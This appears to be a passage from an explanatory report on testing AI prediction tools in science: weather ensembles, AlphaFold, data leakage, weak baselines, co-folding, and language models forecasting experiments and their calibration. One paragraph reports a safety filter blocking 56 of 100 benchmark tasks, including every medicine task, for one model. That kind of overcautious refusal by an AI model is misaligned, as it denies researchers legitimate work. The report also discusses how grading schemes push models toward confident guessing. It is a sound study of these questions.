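AIFS ENS did better than the physics-based ensemble on most measures, with improvements of up to 25%. ECMWF checked both against weather balloons and ground stations as well as its own reconstructions. AIFS ENS predicted temperatures near the ground better at every forecast length, and rainfall better for the first half of the forecast period. It did worse at some heights, including for temperature at a pressure of 100 hPa, roughly 16 kilometres up. At short range it could also look worse against ECMWF's reconstructions but not against direct observations, so the choice of reference can change which system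 appears better.

The physics-based ensemble has also been improving. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the ensemble's errors fell by 10% for surface temperature and wind speed, though rain forecasts improved only slightly and cloud cover forecasts hardly changed. In the same round of verification, ECMWF still found AIFS ENS better for most variables, near the surface and higher up. ECMWF upgraded both systems in 2026, so these results describe the earlier versions. A forecaster who cares about one variable in one region should look at the scores for that variable and region.

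The AI ensemble also needs far less computing power. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. This is partly because it uses a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km. Researchers could therefore run much larger ensembles, which would help them study rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 forecasts will show it, but about ten out of 1,000 forecasts will. However, a larger ensemble only reduces the effect of chance, and can't correct a model that gives the event the wrong probability.

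These savings apply only to the forecasting step. Weather services can't yet do without physics-based models. AIFS ENS still needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which ECMWF produces by combining observations with its physics-based model. AIFS ENS was also trained on archives made the same way.

### What the two successes have in common

Both tools learned from large archives that other people had spent decades building. Journals have required researchers to deposit protein structures since the 1990s, and the Protein Data Bank has standardised them. Measuring its roughly 130,000 distinct structures at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion. Weather models depend on decades of observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations. A field without such an archive can't build a tool like AlphaFold just by buying more computing power.

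Both also have well-defined targets, such as an atom's position or the temperature in Paris at noon tomorrow, and a developer can calculate how wrong a prediction was. The question "Does this treatment work?" is less precise because the answer depends on the dose, the patients and what counts as working. The Innovation Growth Lab adds that AlphaFold dealt with a problem that was holding up a whole field and had a vast number of possible solutions.

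AlphaFold and AIFS do not need goals of their own. Their developers trained them to match past records, and they return only protein coordinates and weather maps. People decide which protein to study or whether to issue a storm warning. These tools are good evidence that predictors can help research without being agents. They are much weaker evidence that a general predictor such as Scientist AI could do the same, because it would have to answer many questions that have no archive of past records and no agreed way to score the answer.

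The two tools differ most in how often anyone checks their predictions. ECMWF can compare every forecast with the actual weather within about two weeks, so it can detect and correct a decline in accuracy. The Protein Data Bank holds about 250,000 entries and grows by around 10% a year. Even if every new entry tested a different AlphaFold prediction, checking all 200 million would take about 8,000 years at the current pace. The proteins that researchers choose to measure also aren't a random sample, so good results on them may not apply to the rest. Most scientific predictions are more like AlphaFold's than like weather forecasts, in that researchers test a few carefully and have to decide how far to trust the others.

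## Why do tools with good test scores fail on new cases?

Developers usually estimate a tool's accuracy by testing it on known cases that they kept out of its training. This works if the held-out cases are like the ones people will use the tool on, but often they aren't, or they contain hints that a real user wouldn't have. Even a score without these problems can mislead if the developers compare the tool with a poor alternative, or if the tool predicts something slightly different from what researchers need.

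### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when the training or test data include information that wouldn't be available in real use, which makes a tool look more accurate than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A model can score very well this way, but a doctor who knows that a patient takes the drugs doesn't need the prediction.

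Other leaks are harder to spot. In a study of tissue images, different images of the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Suppose a tool classifies 60% of images correctly for new patients and 95% for patients in its training data. If 40% of the test images show patients from the training data, the tool will score 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74% on the test, but only 60% on a hospital's new patients.

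Leakage can also happen when researchers clean their data. They often fill gaps in a dataset with estimates based on the other entries. If they do this before separating the training cases from the test cases, the estimates in each set will depend partly on the other set. If the estimates also use the outcomes, the inputs will contain information about what the tool is supposed to predict.

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. These totals depend on which fields researchers have reviewed, so they don't show how common leakage is overall. One review found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another in 156 of 171 law papers. Most reviewers read the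 papers but not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four had leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure of how often a model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace. According to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), which discusses an earlier draft of the reanalysis, the corrected models also failed to beat the rule that a country will be at war this year if it was at war last year.

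Leakage affected the simple models too, but the complex ones fit the false patterns more closely. So leakage can inflate every score and also change which method looks best. Peer review doesn't reliably catch it. All four papers appeared in leading journals, and nobody could have found the errors without looking at the code. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone noticed a leak.

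A clean test can still be too small. Another of the 12 papers tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The model scored 0.85 on the same scale, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. The model wasn't significantly better than the alternatives.

### Weak baselines

The equations that describe how air and water flow take a long time to solve, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solutions. Conventional programs solve the equations on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but rougher answer. Suppose a conventional program takes 100 seconds to get within 0.1% of the right answer on a fine grid, and half a second to get within 5% on a coarser one. A network that takes one second to get within 5% is 100 times faster than the program on the fine grid, but slower than the program on the coarser grid, which is just as accurate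 as the network.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison between machine learning and conventional methods. Both methods must have the same accuracy or the same running time, and the conventional method must be an efficient one for the problem. They found 76 articles claiming that machine learning had outperformed a conventional method on fluid-related equations. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which outperformed machine learning in seven. The table shows four of the ten.

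| Problem | Speed of the network, as first reported | Speed against a stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| A substance carried by a current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

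The ten papers were mostly highly cited ones on simple problems, so the seven-in-ten figure isn't an estimate for the whole field. The review also left out weather forecasting, where developers have compared AI models with a strong baseline, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers were leaving out bad results. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional method, 80% compared speed or use of computing resources in the abstract. Of 60 papers about a type of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional methods, only 8% made that comparison in the abstract and only 12% made it anywhere. A scientist who relied on published results would therefore learn of most cases where the tools beat conventional methods but few where they did worse.

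Biology has had a similar problem. Biologists want to predict how a cell will respond when they change the activity of particular genes, because they can't test every combination. With 20,000 genes, there are about 200 million pairs. To make these predictions, several groups have built foundation models, which are large networks trained on measurements from millions of cells.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning tools with deliberately crude rules. The data came from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The tools learned from all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One rule combined the two single-gene effects.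 For example, if activating gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and activating gene B triples it, the rule predicts that activating both will increase it sixfold. All the tools had substantially larger errors than this rule, even though it used no data on pairs.

Researchers study pairs of genes mainly to find cases where two genes together do something that their separate effects wouldn't suggest. The additive rule can't predict these cases, but none of the tools found them better than a rule that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. In a separate test on genes that the tools had never seen altered, none consistently beat the average of the training results.

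The developers had reported better results partly because they used easier comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, written by the developers of one of the tools, compared its single-gene predictions with a baseline that predicts no change, a method based on known gene networks, and an earlier tool called CPA. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that CPA was never designed to predict the effects of unseen genes.

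The researchers asked the tools' developers to check that their code used the tools properly. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published comparison uses the original code. The comparison covers only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other studies have found much the same. *Systema* reports that simple averages performed about as well as three leading tools across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

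The question was still open in 2026. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* states that "the jury is still out", noting that newer studies have found measures on which foundation models do better, and recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. On the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports another success for a simpler method.

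The most accurate method in the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues was a simple linear model first trained on data from gene-altering experiments in another type of cell. This suggests that more of these experiments would improve predictions more than larger networks or more measurements of undisturbed cells would.

### Memorised neighbours

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, will fit into a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" tools predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these tools on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures made public after the tools' training data ended on 30 September 2021.

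Each structure was compared with the most similar one in the training data. The similarity score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the binding pockets match with how closely the ligands overlap in shape, position and chemistry. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its measured position and the distances between ligand and protein were also accurate. All four tools succeeded more often on structures similar to their training data.

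Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar structures were simply harder to predict. They used docking, an older method that fits a ligand into a protein using approximate physics. Given the protein's measured shape and the location of the pocket, the docking program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and making small adjustments. On familiar structures, this came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate when only the ligand's position counted.

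*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested the tools by changing the proteins. One example was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of CDK2's binding pocket help to hold it. The researchers removed this attraction by replacing every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, but all four tools still put ATP in the pocket. When they used phenylalanine instead, which is bulky enough to fill the space, two of the tools still left ATP entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

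They repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. After they disrupted the pocket, the model kept more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly in the same position. Nobody had measured the altered proteins, so the expected results came from chemical reasoning, and some of the ligands might still bind. But overlapping atoms are physically implausible in any protein.

A larger test on new data was more encouraging. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested tools on 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their actual positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy hardly depended on how chemically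 similar a ligand was to those in its training data.

These findings may be compatible. Up to 326 of the team's Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the tools' training cutoff, and the new ligands tended to bind to the same few parts of the pocket. A chemically new ligand that binds in a familiar way could still score high on Škrinjar and colleagues' similarity measure. The tools did badly when the protein changed shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of 19 cases in which part of the protein's backbone twisted, and none of the 20 in which a loop opened. A chemist modifying known ligands for a well-studied protein therefore has more reason to trust these tools than one looking for a new way to bind it.

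Newer tools may do better. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, claims that its IsoDDE system succeeds on 50% of the least familiar structures in Runs N' Poses, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. But IsoDDE is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that outside scientists can only guess how to achieve similar results.

### Unprecedented cases

Some of the events that people most want to predict have no close precedent. Sun and colleagues studied this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by training two versions of the weather model FourCastNet, one on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015 and the other on the same data without any tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale. They then tested both versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

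The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast the category 5 storms accurately. It hadn't learned from weaker storms how strong a cyclone could become. An ordinary test wouldn't have revealed this weakness. Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong cyclones removed from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These had some success with category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

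An extreme event can have precedents. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, and the two operational models improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than across the globe. Unusual behaviour can be more of a problem than strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the Pangu-Weather model predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but fell short on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

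Conformal prediction can't help with a kind of storm that has never occurred, just as it can't help with a new chemical family, because it has no past errors to work from.

### Stable crystals that may not be new or useful

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a list of 2.2 million crystal structures that their GNoME system had predicted to be stable, of which about 381,000 were the most promising. A crystal can count as stable based on its calculated energy even if nobody knows how to make it, it barely differs from a known material, or it has no use.

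Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list of 381,000 predicted materials in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many closely resembled known materials, and some contained scarce radioactive elements that would make them impractical. They expected such a long list to include some strikingly new compounds but found none. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and said that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials independently. The original paper reported 736, about 0.2% of the list, but this isn't a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

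The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, tried to make predicted materials. It mixed and heated powders, then used software to identify the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2023, its team reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab hadn't discovered any new materials.

One of Leeman and colleagues' main objections was that the predictions ignored disorder. The predicted crystals had each element in its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two elements share the same positions at random. The group thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software, but said the aim had been to show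 what an autonomous laboratory could do.

If the critics are right, the predictions ignored disorder, and the A-Lab's software repeated the error by identifying disordered products as the predicted ordered crystals. An automated experiment is a weak check on a prediction if both rely on the same assumption.

### How to test a tool before relying on it

The easiest check is to compare the tool with a simple baseline. For predicting civil wars, the baseline could be last year's outcome, and for pairs of genes, the sum of their separate effects. For co-folding, a tester can copy the ligand's position from the nearest known structure. If the tool can't beat the baseline, there is little reason to test it further for that task.

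The next step is to split the data properly, which the tester should do before filling in missing values or choosing which inputs to use. If a tool will predict the future, every test case should also be more recent than the training data. But recent cases can still closely resemble old ones. All the structures in the Runs N' Poses benchmark became public after the training cutoff, yet about 75% of the ligands had a similarity score above 50. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark that developers often use, 87% of the structures scored above 50.

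Testers therefore also need to split the data by similarity, grouping similar cases and keeping each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. This depends on measuring the right kind of similarity. A common rule treats proteins as different if they share less than 40% of their sequence, but Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs below that threshold that have the same pocket and bind ligands in the same way.

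Testers should then report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases, so that a laboratory can estimate how often the tool will succeed on its own mix. If a tool succeeds on 80% of familiar cases and 25% of unfamiliar ones, a laboratory whose cases are only 20% familiar should expect a success rate of 36%. The test also needs enough unfamiliar cases to give a precise estimate. If a tool gets 5 out of 20 unfamiliar cases right, its true success rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

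Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers also publish a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about possible leaks. The sheet would have revealed the errors in all four civil-war papers, but readers can't verify the answers without the code and data.

The most demanding check is a blind contest, a prospective test run by independent organisers. The best-known example, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, or will soon measure, but haven't published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. A team can't quietly leave out the proteins it predicted badly. These safeguards made AlphaFold 2's success at CASP in 2020 convincing.

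McGreivy and Hakim want funders to support similar contests in other fields, on problems that matter to scientists, are hard for existing methods, and have answers that can be checked. A contest also needs enough unfamiliar cases. For its 2024 round, CASP obtained unpublished protein–ligand structures from drug companies, but Škrinjar and colleagues say the set was too small, and some of the structures too similar to public ones, to support firm conclusions about deep-learning tools.

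A laboratory can run a small version of this test with its own unpublished results, as Kim and colleagues did with Mac1.

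## Can language models predict experiments that have not been run?

Until LawZero finishes building Scientist AI, language models are the closest thing to a general scientific predictor that anyone can test, because they will attempt any question a scientist can put into words.

A model can be good at one kind of prediction and bad at another. It might correctly rank drug A above drug B for lowering blood pressure but misjudge how much either one lowers it. Even if most of its estimates are good, its stated confidence might not help a scientist tell which ones to trust.

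### Choosing between two abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models on BrainBench, which uses abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each abstract so that the study had a different but plausible result, and the test-taker had to pick the original from the two versions.

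The researchers inferred each model's choice from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rather than by asking it a question. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next word as if it had two equally likely options.

In a test using 200 pairs of abstracts, fifteen language models picked the correct abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Even the neuroscientists who rated their knowledge of a topic most highly reached 66.2%.

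The models might have been trained on the original abstracts. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for text that was hard to compress but had low perplexity. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. However, on models whose exact training data they knew, the check barely separated scientific papers in that data from papers outside it. More convincing evidence is that the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and that a model the researchers trained from scratch, without any of the test abstracts, also beat the experts.

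The models also did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods too. But BrainBench is easier than real forecasting because the correct result is always one of the two options, while researchers planning an experiment have to think of the possible results themselves.

### Estimating the size of an effect

Social scientists have asked models for more detailed predictions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024 working paper) used GPT-4 to simulate participants' answers in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Across 476 effects, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85, which matched or exceeded that of human forecasters. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science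 study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 in a study of emotions and gender, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. Suppose five messages raise vaccination rates by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, but every prediction is twice the real effect.

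GPT-4 made roughly this mistake. Its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at QUT in Australia. *Nature* published a later version of the study in July 2026. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) had reported the same problem in three models used to repeat 156 psychology experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but at two to three times the size found in human studies. They were less successful with interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, and with socially sensitive topics.

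Because of this overestimate, researchers who use the model's predictions to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit too few. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so an experiment designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the real one. Since the error is fairly consistent, researchers could halve the model's predictions, provided that their experiment resembles the ones in the study.

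That condition may not hold outside surveys. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which test people in everyday settings. The report adds that human forecasters also overestimate effects. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, found more encouraging results, with an accuracy of about 78% over 276 field experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*. The two findings are hard to compare because a model can predict an experiment's conclusion correctly without getting the size of the effect right.

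### Predicting which AI research idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave language models two AI research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a program that found relevant papers for them.

Training on past outcomes seems to improve predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that relatively cheap models did as well as or better than leading models after training on comparisons of research ideas with known outcomes. The comparisons came from public leaderboards and covered only language processing, and the paper doesn't show that the predictions help anyone choose better projects.

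*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It uses more than 2,600 records of experiments in nine research settings. When models received lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose by 0.27. When the models helped select experiments over several rounds, the largest improvement found was 15.8% bigger with lessons from the same setting and 11.6% bigger with lessons from other settings. These lessons could improve the rankings more than switching to another model did, so a laboratory might gain more from keeping good records of its experiments than from buying access to a newer model.

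### Results from physics, chemistry and biology

Predicting results could save much more time and money in a physical laboratory than on a computer, where experiments are easy to repeat. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They used papers from after March 2025, which they say is later than the models' training data, and turned off web search. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation.

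Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would give a score of roughly 10% to 13%, only slightly below the weakest models. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own notes first, their accuracy usually fell.

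The models in that study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026. In each task, the models predict how candidates, such as reaction conditions or antibody variants, rank on a measured result. One hundred tasks come from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments. The models worked as agents that could search the web and run software for up to eight hours. The researchers hid the names of the source studies and told the agents not to look up the answers.

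The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. For $n$ candidates without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's predicted and actual rank. Suppose the true order of five reactions, from worst to best, is A, B, C, D, E. The predicted orders C, B, A, E, D and B, A, E, D, C both score 0.5. But a laboratory that tests only the top two would find the best reaction, E, with the first ranking and miss it with the second. A laboratory should therefore also ask how often the best candidate appears near the top.

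On the published experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.478, but it answered only 44 of the 100 tasks. A safety filter blocked the other 56, including every medicine task, as biological risks. GPT-6 Astra answered all 100 and averaged 0.431. It did no better at its highest effort setting, which took nearly five times as long. Half of the scored rankings put at least 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

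Tu and colleagues avoided experiments whose results followed an obvious trend, and they chose many of the tasks partly because GPT-6 Astra had done poorly on them in a pilot. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on a random selection of experiments.

The 16 unpublished experiments are the best protection against memorised answers, because no model could have read their results. Laboratories had already measured those results, so the test wasn't strictly prospective. Twelve of the 13 configurations did significantly better than random, though their success depended heavily on the question. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07 when ranking eight electrolytes by the range of voltages they can withstand. A battery laboratory could save time by using the first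 set of rankings, but the second would be about as useful as choosing at random.

### Why models can be confidently wrong

A laboratory could cope with this unevenness if the models warned when they were likely to be wrong. Sehwag and colleagues asked models and experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each question was to answer without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they considered impossible and about 80% of those they considered very feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave.

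An expert who answered only the questions with the top rating would give useful advice, but a model that did the same would still be wrong four times out of five. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so a laboratory could have a scientist choose which questions to give a model.

This is partly because language models first learn by imitating text. Scientific papers usually state their findings without giving a probability that they're true, and a model that continues a description of an experiment in the same style will sound equally sure. The contextualization step in the Scientist AI design is meant to address this. A model's confidence rating is also generated text, so it may not reflect anything the model has calculated about the answer.

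This may be why BrainBench gave a more encouraging result. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts, and the models were right more often when the difference was large. A perplexity difference isn't a probability, so this result doesn't show that the models are calibrated, but the difference could still help a laboratory decide which predictions to check first.

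Common ways of grading models also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and nothing from declining. If developers train models to do well on such tests, the models will learn to guess. A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess that is right with probability $q$ is worthwhile only when

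$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

Rewarding models for answers that people like can also damage calibration, if people prefer a definite answer to an honest "about 50%". BrainBench offers some evidence, but it is indirect because the benchmark measured accuracy, not calibration. The conversational versions of models were about two to four percentage points less accurate than the original versions, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the conversational training was responsible.

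### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can instead train a model with a reward that includes a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gives an answer and a probability $p$ that the answer is right. It earns one point for a right answer and loses $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence then earns −1, but the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

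$$q - \left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The model does best by reporting $p = q$, and it still gains by choosing the answer with the highest $q$, so the extra term doesn't discourage correct answers.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on biological hypotheses. Most of the researchers work at the company Edison Scientific. A typical question is whether a drug will reduce the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability. By design, half of the hypotheses are true, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

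Results published in October 2026 include some of the most recent calibration figures for leading models. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 assigned the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. However, neither model had a significantly better Brier score than always answering 50%.

For example, suppose a model sorts hypotheses into two equal groups. In the first group, 75% are true, but the model gives each a 40% chance. In the second, 25% are true, and the model gives each a 10% chance. The model ranks a true hypothesis above a false one 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Its Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With the correct probabilities of 75% and 25%, it would score about 0.19.

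The real models also gave probabilities that were too low. This may have been reasonable, because most drugs leave most genes more or less unchanged, and Igoe and colleagues hadn't told the models that the questions were balanced. But when the researchers told the models to start from 50%, their calibration improved only modestly and their rankings got worse.

Igoe and colleagues got better results by training several versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on proper scores. The most accurate version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. The versions that wrote out their probabilities were the best calibrated, with an average gap of about three percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Reasoning in words before answering didn't help the trained model.

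Better probabilities also led to better choices of experiment. In a task based on the same data, a trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best of the leading models. This is some of the first evidence that a language model's probabilities can help choose between hypotheses, but it comes from existing data, not new laboratory work.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. Igoe and colleagues trained the model on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third. It kept 70% of the full model's performance on the drug data but only 26% on studies linking genes to human traits. Its calibration transferred, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. So on an unfamiliar subject, a model like this may give well-calibrated probabilities that are too close to the base rate to be very useful.

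Even the finding about calibration may not hold elsewhere. In all three kinds of data, half of the hypotheses were true, and the model may simply have learned to expect that rate. If it expected the same rate in a search where one candidate in 100 works, it would be badly overconfident.

### Mechanisms or familiar patterns?

Correct predictions don't show that a model has learned the mechanism behind a result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't depend on the structure of human language. Bickley similarly warns that in social science, an accurate forecast can make researchers think they understand people's behaviour better than they do.

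A pattern in past results may be enough to predict the next experiment if it resembles earlier ones. Chemists can usefully rank electrolytes by conductivity without a full theory of how ions move. But a pattern can fail without warning when a new factor becomes important. Tu and colleagues found that agents often relied on simple rules of the form "more of this gives more of that". When the agents ran simulations, the less successful ones often calculated a quantity that was easy to compute but didn't determine the result.

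Different models also tend to use the same patterns. In Tu and colleagues' tests, two agents' rankings had a correlation of 0.52 on average, but their correlation with the measurements was only 0.33. A laboratory should therefore treat agreement among five models as much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent opinions.

Adding a scientist's prediction to a model's may improve accuracy more than adding another model's. On BrainBench, questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others (a correlation of 0.75), but the correlation with which questions were hard for human experts was only 0.15. Bickley reports that in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

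Every model could also learn the same misleading pattern from the published literature, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 40 out of 100 treatments work, and researchers publish 36 of the successes but only 20 of the 60 failures. Then 64% of the published treatments work, and a model trained only on the papers might expect 64% of new treatments to work instead of 40%. BrainBench wouldn't reveal this bias, since all its correct answers come from published papers.

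*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models inherit this bias, and proposes testing this by giving models only the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking for each trial's probability of success. The paper predicts that models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed, but doesn't report a result. The low probabilities in Igoe and colleagues' study don't show whether models inherit the bias, because large screening experiments record negative results as well as positive ones. The proposed test would work best with trials that finished after the models' training data ended, since that data may otherwise include the trials' results.

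## How can predictions be used as evidence without biasing the result?

Researchers often need a value for every case in a large dataset but can measure only a few. Suppose ecologists want to know how much wood an average forest plot contains. Field crews have measured 100 randomly chosen plots. The ecologists have only satellite images of another 10,000 plots and a tool that predicts the amount of wood from the images.

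If the ecologists average the 10,000 predictions as if they were measurements, any bias in the tool will carry over into their answer. If the tool predicts two tonnes too much on average, the answer will be two tonnes too high, however many plots they add. The usual formula for uncertainty also ignores the tool's errors, so they will report a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

### Correcting an average

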